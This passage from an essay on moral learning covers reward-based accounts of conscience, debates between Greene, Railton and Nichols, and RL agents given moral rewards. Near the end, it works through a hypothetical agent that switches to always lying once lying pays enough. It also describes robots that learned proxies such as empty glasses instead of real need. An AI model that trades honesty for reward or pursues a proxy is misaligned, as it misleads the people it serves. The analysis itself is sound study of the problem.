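D = bias + γμ × min(A, B) + γ(1 − μ)(B − b) − (1 − γ)b

A and B are the players' points, and b is the bonus. The bias is a preference for declining, whatever the stakes. A higher γ means more concern for the other player's outcome. μ ranges from 0, for someone who wants the largest total, to 1, for someone who wants to protect the worse-off player.

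Suppose Player A has 8 points, Player B has 4 and the bonus is 6, so taking it would raise the total by 2. If the bias is 0 and γ is 0.8, a person with μ = 0.1 gets D = −2.32 and will probably take the bonus. A person with μ = 0.9 gets D = +1.52 and will probably decline it. The two care equally about outcomes for others but differ in which outcomes matter to them. The researchers used the fitted values to sort participants into four types.

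| Type | Share | When they took the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally selfish | 20% | Regardless of the stakes |
| Cost-sensitive | 25% | More often as the bonus grew |
| Efficiency-sensitive | 39% | When the bonus exceeded Player B's points |
| Harm-sensitive | 16% | Only when Player B had little to lose |

The four types largely agreed about which choices were appropriate. These judgments depended on both the total points and the worse-off player's points, while choices depended, on average, only on the total. In an experiment where 72 people both judged and chose, their judgments didn't significantly predict their own choices. But the researchers paid people to match the majority's judgments, so the judgments show what participants believed the norm was, which may differ from their own moral views.

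Participants judged it somewhat worse to destroy Player B's points than to fail to restore them, which is consistent with believing in a side constraint against harming people. But this judgment had little effect on their behavior, since they failed to help only 2.5 percentage points more often than they destroyed points.

This game differs from the decision about the dam because the person who decides also receives the gain. An efficiency-sensitive participant may care about the total, or may use it as an excuse to take the money. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* studied unaffected bystanders who could pay to punish a wrongdoer or help a victim. Across 100 situations, a model with seven motives best explained the choices of 157 people in a laboratory and 1,258 online. When punishing or helping was expensive, people behaved as if they hardly noticed the inequality between the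 others.

Lugrin and colleagues then tested whether 358 new participants would change their choices after learning how others behaved. Participants guessed what 11 earlier players had done, or how those players had judged the choices, and then saw the answers. The researchers selected the earlier players to make generosity or selfishness seem common, or judgments seem strict or lenient. The table shows how often participants declined the bonus afterwards, compared with before.

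| What participants saw | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mostly generous choices | +6.5 |
| Strict judgments | +5.4 |
| Mostly selfish choices | −10.7 |
| Lenient judgments | −2.8 |

Selfish examples had the largest effect, and harm-sensitive participants, the most considerate group, reacted most strongly to them. Lugrin and colleagues found that these participants declined the bonus 19.1 points less often after seeing selfish choices, compared with an average drop of 9.3 points for the other types. Some of the larger drop may be regression to the mean, since the group was unusually generous to begin with, but probably not all of it, because harm-sensitive participants didn't change significantly in the other three conditions. Unconditionally selfish participants didn't change significantly in any condition, although those who saw selfish choices had little room to become more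 selfish.

Most participants (73 percent) stayed the same type. The study had no group that saw neutral information, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from any general drift over the session. The shares of the four types may also be specific to university students. Lugrin and colleagues cite research in Switzerland that used a different classification and found that people averse to inequality made up almost half of the general population but hardly any of the students.

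### Agents with more than one moral theory

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right could give an agent several. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) made an early attempt at this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using agents that faced trolley cases on small grids. One theory counted every harm, and the other counted only harms the agent caused. The designer assigned each theory a credence, or degree of belief.

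The theories' scores have no common unit, so adding them would make the result depend on the choice of units. Ecoffet and Lehman tried two voting methods instead. In the first, each theory had a budget of votes. When there was only one decision to make, each theory put all its votes on its favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. The second method, variance voting, divided each theory's scores by how much they varied. It responded to the number of people at risk and could reach compromises, but adding an option that neither theory favoured could change its decision.

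The table shows Ecoffet and Lehman's scores for a case with five people on the main track, one on the side track, and an agent that has 60 percent credence in the theory that counts every harm.

| Option | Every harm counts | Only harm the agent causes counts |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley, hitting one | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so it hits five | −5 | 0 |
| Trigger a disaster | −300 | −10 |

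For simplicity, suppose the scores vary only within this one decision. If a disaster is impossible, each theory's two scores are 2 standard deviations apart. Support for diverting is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, against 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts the trolley. If a disaster is possible, the −300 raises the standard deviation so much that the difference between one victim and five is tiny by comparison. Support for diverting falls to 0.6 × 0.03 ≈ 0.02, against 0.4 × 0.22 ≈ 0.09 for doing nothing. The agent lets the trolley hit five people because of an option it would never choose. Voting with budgets avoided this problem in Ecoffet and Lehman's test. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any deterministic voting method has some flaw, unless one theory always determines the outcome.

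Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, combined ethical principles in agents that lived together and gathered berries. Each agent could collect only one colour of berry, and some colours were more plentiful than others. Agents could eat berries or throw them to one another, and an episode ended after 200 steps or when all the agents had died. After each action, an agent received an internal reward if its principle's measure had risen, or an internal punishment if it had fallen. Agents that combined principles received the average of three signals, which were based on total welfare, the worst-off agent's welfare and equality. The table gives the averages for each society.

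| Agents' principle | Inequality (lower is better) | Fewest berries held by an agent | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Raise the total | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Help the worst-off | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.2 |
| Equalise | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| Combined | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The combined agents did better than each single-principle society on the measure its principle was meant to improve. For example, they had a higher total than agents that tried to raise the total. But agents that helped the worst-off had the highest total, and agents that tried to equalise left the worst-off with the most berries. Some of the differences are very small, and these preliminary results don't show how much the figures varied between episodes.

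Agents trained to raise the total didn't achieve the highest one, probably partly because their inner reward depended on whether the total had risen but not on how much. An act that added five berries earned the same inner reward as one that added a single berry. The result is therefore not an argument against utilitarianism as a moral theory, since a utilitarian choosing between these societies would pick the one whose agents helped the worst-off, because its total was higher.

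Other researchers have found that fairness can raise total welfare. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), agents that tried to help the worst-off produced more welfare and less inequality than agents that did not. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) used a game in which agents have to clean up pollution so that food can grow. When the agents differed from one another, a fairness objective produced more total reward than a utilitarian one and kept agents from settling into very specialised and unequal roles. If agents learned perfectly, no objective could produce a higher total than maximising the total, so the advantage of fairness must come from how these agents learn, perhaps because it makes a good arrangement easier to find or keep.

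The results also depend on how strongly the designer rewards fairness. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Agents consistently split the money equally only when the incentive to be fair passed a moderate threshold. Such results are hard to compare. In their review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that research teams rarely used the same test settings and usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, rather than with one that followed a different theory.

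The setting can determine which principle looks best. In the berry game, a spare berry may keep a hungry agent alive, so helping the worst-off often raises total welfare. If a berry is worth 1 to a well-fed agent and 4 to a hungry one, the total rises by 3 when the well-fed agent gives it to the hungry one. But suppose the worst-off agent has an illness and gains only 0.25 from each berry. Giving it one would then lower the total by 0.75, and a designer would have to choose between maximizing the total and helping the worst-off agent.

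## Whether a conscience learned from reward can be trusted

A designer who has to choose between raising total welfare and helping the worst-off person may rely on a moral intuition, a judgment that seems true without any argument for it. If the learning theories are correct, the designer's intuitions, like other people's, come largely from past rewards and punishments. Philosophers disagree about how much this should lower our confidence in those intuitions.

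### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to weaken a belief by explaining where it came from. Against a learned conscience, it runs as follows:

1. People's moral intuitions reflect what has brought reward and punishment, either to them or to those they learned from.
2. Rewards and punishments need not follow what is right.
3. So the fact that an act seems wrong gives little support to the claim that it is wrong.

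The experiments described earlier at least partly support the first premise, since Maier and colleagues changed people's attitudes to harm by changing how 13 stories ended. Suttee and other harmful norms that persist support the second. But these premises alone don't establish the conclusion, because a source of information can be fallible and still be worth using, as a thermometer is.

Suppose an act has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and people feel that 80 percent of wrong acts are wrong. If they have the same feeling about 20 percent of acts that are not wrong, the feeling raises the probability that the act is wrong to 80 percent. If they have it about 60 percent of acts that are not wrong, the probability rises only to 57 percent, and if they have it about 80 percent of them, the feeling is no evidence. The argument therefore depends on how closely rewards have followed right and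 wrong for the kind of act in question. Even where they haven't followed closely, the argument doesn't show that an intuition is false, because people can learn something true from unreliable rewards.

### Greene's case against refusing to push

Joshua Greene once suggested that the aversion to pushing a man off a footbridge was largely inborn. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, accepts Cushman's and Crockett's view that people mostly learn this aversion, but argues that this does little to justify it. Good intuitions require experience that resembles the cases a person will later judge. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not when fishing through the ice in Manitoba. Good intuitions also require feedback that reflects the right values. If a rat's favourite food contains a slow, undetectable poison, every meal is rewarding, so the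 rat learns to eat food that will kill it.

The footbridge case fails the requirement about experience, because pushing people off high places almost always has terrible results, but in this case it has the best possible result. Greene thinks the aversion to pushing is a good response to ordinary violence, but that people are wrong to apply it here. He imagines three talking rats that learned to press a lever for food and are now full. The first, who stands for Kant, keeps pressing out of duty. The second, who stands for Aristotle, keeps pressing because a rat of good character would. The third, who stands for Mill, notices that pressing does nobody any good and stops, although stopping feels wrong.

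Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* begins with a passage in which Kant says that everyone immediately sees masturbation as a violation of duty, but that this is harder to prove rationally. Greene suspects that in much deontological philosophy, too, the feeling comes first and the justification later.

Feedback can make moral intuitions unreliable in disputes between groups, because children learn what their own community approves of. People on opposite sides of an argument about abortion or capital punishment can each have intuitions that their neighbours have rewarded for years, but if those intuitions contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Greene trusts intuition much more in everyday dealings within a group, where people have plenty of relevant experience and mostly agree that lying and stealing are wrong.

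The comparison with rats assumes part of what Greene needs to prove. A rat presses the lever only to get food, so pressing becomes pointless when the rat is full. But someone who believes that killing an innocent person is wrong in itself has a reason not to push people besides the usual bad results, so saving five lives doesn't make their refusal pointless. In *The normative insignificance of neuroscience*, Berker (2009) raised a similar objection to earlier arguments by Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer. Berker argued that such arguments depend on moral intuitions about which features of an act matter, and that the findings about the brain add nothing to them.

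It can also be hard to say which problems are unfamiliar. Greene argued in 2014 that people should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when they face an unfamiliar problem, and *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises this notion of unfamiliarity. Few people have stood on a footbridge above a runaway trolley, but many have had to decide whether to hurt someone for a good cause, so whether the case is familiar depends on how one describes it.

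### Does the argument also count against utilitarianism?

People may also have learned from rewards that saving five lives is better than saving one. Adults praise children for helping, and praise them more for helping more people. Maier and colleagues' stories also made people more willing to accept harm for a greater good. If learning from reward discredits the refusal to push one person to save five, it seems to discredit the willingness to push as well.

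Greene agrees that utilitarianism rests on some basic judgment of value, such as that happiness is good and more of it is better. But he distinguishes a value placed on a goal from a value placed on a kind of act. An aversion to pushing can become outdated when pushing no longer has its usual results, whereas a person who values happiness can work out which act will now produce it. Greene concludes that people arrive at consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately matter, when they apply model-based thinking to morality's first principles.

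This answers only part of the objection. A goal can't become outdated in the way a habit can, but bad feedback can still teach someone the wrong goal. The rat with the poisoned food would be no safer if it planned its route to each meal. Greene makes this point about the rat, and it also applies to a person who has learned to value only the happiness of their own group. A model-based learner can pursue any goal, including protecting rights or keeping promises, so model-based learning doesn't favour total happiness over these.

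A deontologist can also start from general principles. The lecture slides *Quick objections* quote the philosopher Peter Königs, who argues that evidence against our reactions to particular cases need not much worry deontologists who already trust general intuitions more. Someone might reject the push because each person has a separate life to lead, which is the reason Nozick gave for side constraints, and not because pushing feels horrible. A debunker would then have to explain away the principle itself.

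Greene's argument is stronger against fanciful examples. Rawls, for instance, asked readers to imagine a society in which slavery maximises happiness. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. If nobody would, slavery could maximise happiness only in a world very unlike ours, and our horror at real slavery is a poor guide to that world. But this doesn't answer Rawls's objection that the slaveholders' gains shouldn't count at all, because a utilitarian counts them in the real world too.

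### Railton's case for learned intuitions

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argues that experience can teach people much more than a list of painful acts. To predict what others will do, a child has to represent what they want, what hurts them and how they see the situation. A rat similarly builds a map of a maze that includes more than its own current position. In Railton's view, such learning can produce judgments that are impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority, and that take account of harm and benefit to everyone affected.

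A torturer can also use knowledge of what hurts people, so Railton needs evidence that learners care about others. He cites studies in which children of 12 to 16 months tried to help people in distress without any reward. In other studies he cites, babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that got in its way, although a later replication in dozens of laboratories found no such preference. He also describes children in meat-eating families who become vegetarian from about the age of six. They give animal suffering as their reason, though nobody at home has rewarded them for considering it.

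Railton doubts that a stored aversion explains the footbridge case. Stored values change slowly, but they do change, and philosophers who have thought about the case for decades still feel that pushing is worse than flipping the switch. Railton suspects that people are also judging what sort of person would push. He explored this by polling students in his ethics classes on several new cases:

- In Beckon, you can save five people by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley.
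- In Wave, you wave five people off the track, but a sixth sees you and steps onto it.
- In Bus, you push a man into a suicide bomber who is about to board a crowded bus, which kills both of them but saves five passengers.

He also asked whether students would trust a friend more or less after learning that the friend had acted. Between 33 and 45 students answered each question.

| Case | Thought one should act | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
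|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |

Students judged beckoning and waving as differently as they judged the push and the switch, although the two movements are almost the same and neither requires force. In Bus, most students approved of a violent push. An aversion to physical violence explains neither result. Ninety percent of students approved of diverting a trolley onto a loop where a man's body will stop it. That involves the subgoal "harm a person", as beckoning a man to his death does, so Cushman would struggle to explain the judgments about beckoning by that subgoal.

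Railton describes the polls as informal, and the cases differ in many ways. But other research suggests that the students' distrust was reasonable, since people who are willing to push tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy. If so, the intuition contains information, which weakens Greene's claim that it comes from the wrong kind of experience. That information is about the person, however, and pushing might still be right even if a callous person would do it and a kind person couldn't. By the end of one course, 56 percent of Railton's students thought one should push, and Railton doesn't claim that either answer is correct.

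Railton's defence of intuition also has conditions. He acknowledges that what people learn is "hostage to the quality of one's learning environment". Learners need varied experience, because someone who meets only a few kinds of people will learn a distorted picture of the rest. They also need honest feedback about the effects of their acts, and they have to notice the suffering of those they hurt.

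### A society that rewards cruelty

Suppose the people of a valley despise the families in the hills above them. Valley adults praise a boy named Daniel whenever he throws a stone at a hill child, and the praise is worth +6 to him. He also minds hurting people, and noticing a hill child's pain is worth −10 to him. If he noticed it every time, throwing a stone would have an average value of −4, and he would stop. But the hill children have learned that crying brings more stones, so they hide their pain, and he notices it only one time in five. Their pain then contributes an average of only −2 per throw, so throwing a stone is worth +4 to him.

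Daniel's sympathy and his learning are both normal. He would stop if he noticed the pain more than 60 percent of the time. The valley meets none of Railton's conditions, because Daniel meets hill people only as targets, adults tell him he has done well, and his victims hide what he has done to them.

Greene's theory clearly implies that Daniel should distrust his conscience, because a biased community trained it. Greene's remedy, reasoning about consequences instead of relying on feelings, is less certain to work. Daniel may consider only what is best for the valley and conclude that the stoning helps by keeping hill families off good land. Such reasoning would lead him to condemn the stoning only if he counted the hill people's welfare, which his upbringing has taught him not to do.

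Railton's theory predicts that Daniel will learn the prejudice but could also unlearn it. Railton cites evidence that children's automatic biases against social groups are not fully established until about the age of six, and that children in a despised group often come to share the low opinion of it. This suggests that they are learning their society's hierarchy and not just favouring people like themselves. Biases weaken most reliably when members of different groups work towards a shared goal, each contributing something and trying to see the others' point of view. Railton also points to how quickly attitudes to gay people changed once many of them were open about their sexuality and others realised that they already had gay friends, relatives and colleagues.

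Greene thinks this may be an unusual case. Gay people are born into families of every kind, including hostile ones, but a white couple with strong racial prejudices won't unexpectedly have a black child. Valley families don't have hill children either, so Daniel may never have a reason to reconsider. Greene and Railton agree about much of this, and Greene describes their dispute as one of emphasis. New experience can improve a conscience like Daniel's, but the people who need it most may be the least likely to seek it.

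### Where the standard of good comes from

To say that Daniel received bad feedback, we need a standard that his feedback should have met. The same problem arises in every model in which people learn from good and bad outcomes, because the update rule requires a reward r. If people learned to find an outcome rewarding, they must have learned it from some earlier reward, which also needs explaining. Maier and colleagues avoided the problem by asking participants to rate the outcomes, but this doesn't explain where the participants got their standards.

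The causal regress ends with inborn rewards. Babies find milk and warmth rewarding without having learned to, and later rewards can build on these. Justifying these rewards is harder, because an inborn reward isn't good just because it came first. People are born with a taste for sugar, but that doesn't show that they should eat as much of it as they want.

Sympathy is the most natural candidate for a starting point. It is concern for another person's welfare, which every major moral theory treats as important, and it can conflict with what a community teaches, as it does in the young vegetarians. But sympathy doesn't extend equally to everyone. Infants tend to favour those who seem similar to them, and Daniel's sympathy did nothing for children whose pain he didn't see.

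Approval covers more, because people can approve or disapprove of almost anything, including harms the learner never notices. For the same reason, it can't be the standard. In the valley, approval teaches cruelty, and it would teach kindness only if the adults already valued it.

Reasoning can correct both. It can show Daniel that a silent child may still be in pain, or that his reasons for objecting to being hit apply equally to hill children. But Greene doubts that reasoning could be the source of values. "Reason by itself doesn't have any ends, or goals," he told Harvard Magazine in *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*. Kantians disagree, holding that reason alone rules out acting on principles that not everyone could follow. If Greene is right, reasoning can extend Daniel's concern to the hill children only because he already cares about someone.

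Another of Railton's polls suggests how this can happen. He asked students whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if swerving would kill its only rider, and 38 percent said yes. At the next class he asked whose position they had imagined themselves in, and 66 percent said the rider's. After seeing this result, 57 percent said the car should swerve, and a week later 63 percent did. The poll had no comparison group, so repeated discussion might have had the same effect. But learning that they had looked at the problem from one side may have given students a reason to reconsider, without anybody rewarding a particular answer.

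Railton notes that people have to start without proof in other areas of knowledge too. An infant has to trust its eyes and memory before it has evidence that they are reliable, and it then learns from experience when to doubt them. Railton treats an infant's initial trust in adults the same way. This is a reasonable defence, but values are harder to correct than memories. Daniel finds a mistake in his memory when the coat he remembers leaving by the door isn't there. But if he expects to enjoy throwing stones and does, he gets no prediction error, no matter how wrong it is to throw them.

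### Inferring rules from evidence

Some philosophers and psychologists think people learn moral rules much as scientists test hypotheses, by asking which rule best explains what they have seen. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use this idea to explain why people learn rules that are narrower than utilitarian ones. A utilitarian cares about a bad outcome whether someone causes it or merely allows it, while many ordinary rules forbid only causing it.

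The explanation relies on the size principle, which also helps explain how children learn words. If every example fits both a narrow hypothesis and a broad one, the narrow one becomes more probable, because the examples would probably have been more varied under the broad one. Suppose a girl is unsure whether a rule forbids her only from putting toys on the stairs, or also from walking past toys that somebody else left there. If there are ten kinds of situation in which she could do each, the narrow rule covers ten and the broad rule covers twenty.

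If her parents are equally likely to correct her in any situation that the rule covers, each particular correction for putting a toy on the stairs has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. Three such corrections are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as probable under the narrow rule. If she first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9, or about 89 percent. She can reach this conclusion without being told that causing a mess differs from allowing one, and without any special aversion to putting toys on stairs.

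People can also learn what kind of rule to expect. In the experiments in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, participants who had learned three rules about consequences tended to expect a new rule to be about consequences too. In another experiment, people who had seen laws that punished accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. So people may expect most rules to be about acts because most of the rules they have encountered were.

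In *Rational Rules*, Nichols concludes that important parts of morality have "rational credentials" because people reach them through sound inference. He adds that some moral rules are also rational in that they help people achieve common goals, and that forming a basic representation of a rule automatically brings some motivation to follow it. If he is right, someone who refuses to push may be applying a rule they had good evidence for, and Greene can't dismiss the refusal as an outdated habit. Nichols's account also supplies a rule that the act breaks, which Ayars found missing from the theory of learned aversion.

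But the girl's evidence is about which rule her parents enforce, and it would be just as strong if the rule were pointless. Nichols argues that people come to believe that whatever the rules don't expressly prohibit is permitted. Daniel has heard many rules against hurting valley children and none against hurting hill children, so he could reason as well as the girl does and correctly infer that his community allows hurting hill children.

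The Overcoming Bias post *Choose* makes a related objection to treating moral learning as rational inference about a single moral truth. If each culture's views were a sound estimate of that truth, people who knew how much other cultures disagreed should become less confident in their own views. Their views should also change unpredictably, because a rational learner who could foresee where the evidence would lead would already hold that view. The post says that moral change usually doesn't look like this. The objection barely weakens the claim that people infer their own community's norms rationally, but it counts against treating the quality of the inference as evidence that the norms are correct.

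### The right act for the wrong reason

Suppose Daniel grows up in a kinder place, and praise teaches him to help strangers. Immanuel Kant would still have asked why he helps. Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price, even a child he could easily cheat, because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but in Kant's view the act has no moral worth because of his motive. If reward produces all of our good conduct, perhaps none of it has moral worth either.

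Kant was also unwilling to give moral worth to helping out of sympathy. According to Railton, Kant believed that sympathetic people are really trying to relieve their own discomfort. David Hume thought that sympathy aims directly at relieving the other person's suffering, and that doing so satisfies us only because we wanted to help. The evidence suggests that people have both kinds of motive. Adults who see someone in pain first show a quick response resembling distress, and within about half a second they begin to consider the other person's point of view. Those more prone to distress than to concern are more likely to withdraw when helping requires a sacrifice, as we would expect of people who mainly want to feel better.

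Defenders of learned morality can reply that a motive's origin is different from its aim. A boy may learn arithmetic to earn gold stars, but twenty years later he adds up a bill correctly because he wants the right total. Likewise, praise may have taught Ines to pay for her eggs, but if she now pays because she owes the farmer money, praise is not her reason. The shopkeeper differs from her because he still aims at profit and would overcharge the child if it paid.

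A Kantian could answer that Ines was merely lucky. In the valley, the same kind of training would have taught her to throw stones, so her good conduct depends on who happened to train her. This is true, but people raised to respect duty also depended on their teachers. Whether Ines can now recognise a bad reason, including one she learned as a child, seems more important.

### When a trained agent responds to reasons

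The question is more precise for software agents, because their designers know what they were rewarded for. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes a right act from a fitting response. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders to look good, or because most doctors have brown eyes, does the right thing for a reason that doesn't support it. Their response would be fitting if they gave the same amount because people are dying.

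Knoks and Slavkovik argue that we can call an agent's behaviour moral only if some reward function represents morality separately from the agent's other goals. They criticise an experiment in which researchers taught a Pac-Man agent not to eat ghosts. The agent learned from demonstrations that mixed scoring points with the supposed moral aim of sparing ghosts, so there was no separate moral standard to judge it by. An agent with several moral reward functions comes closer, because it can represent different considerations. But if their order of importance is fixed, it can't let a promise matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another.

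A separate moral reward is not enough, because it can reward the wrong acts. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an example in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It learns to ask first and then do whichever earns the ethical reward, even if that is killing. The example's own standard would then count killing as moral. It would also count Daniel's stone-throwing as moral if the valley's adults set the reward.

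They also see a difficulty in treating a reward as a reason. A child's drowning is a reason to jump in, but a reward of +10 doesn't show whether the act would save a life, keep a promise or do a little of both. Their own account of fittingness has a similar problem when they apply it to agents. They suggest calling a choice fitting if it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward. But a policy only specifies what an agent does in each situation, not why, and the donor who cares about brown eyes shows that an agent can make the right choice for the wrong reason.

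Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging agents by whether their good conduct lasts. They argue that systems that obey fixed rules cope badly with unclear or changing situations, and that maximising a single reward hides conflicts between values. In their view, a virtuous agent has habits that persist when incentives or partners change, so researchers should reverse the rewards and see what the agent does.

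One method Ghasemi and Crowley discuss gives the agent a template of virtuous behaviour and penalises departures from it. The agent maximises E[R] − λL, where E[R] is its expected reward, L is the average squared difference between its probability of choosing each act and the template's, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent can lie or tell the truth, the template is honest 90 percent of the time, and lying earns 1 more than honesty. With λ = 5, the agent does best by telling the truth 80 percent of the time. If lying earns 10 more, it does best by always lying. A larger λ raises the reward needed to make constant lying the best choice, but for any finite λ, a large enough reward will do so. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single reward, and suggest that this may be a limit of the standard approach.

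Good behavior can also last for the wrong reason. Suppose a trainer rewards robots for bringing water to thirsty people, all of whom happen to be holding empty glasses. Three robots behave identically in training but have learned to respond to different things.

| What the robot responds to | Rewards stop, person is thirsty and holds an empty glass | Rewards continue, person has drunk enough and holds an empty glass |
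|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Does nothing | Brings water |
| Empty glasses | Brings water | Brings water |
| Thirst | Brings water | Does nothing |

Ghasemi and Crowley's test corresponds to the middle column, and the robot that looks for empty glasses passes it. The last column shows which robot responds to the reason for helping, because that robot stops when the reason is gone, even though helping is still rewarded. This is weaker evidence if the trainer has already rewarded robots for leaving people alone once they have drunk enough, since a robot that responds only to reward could then stop too.
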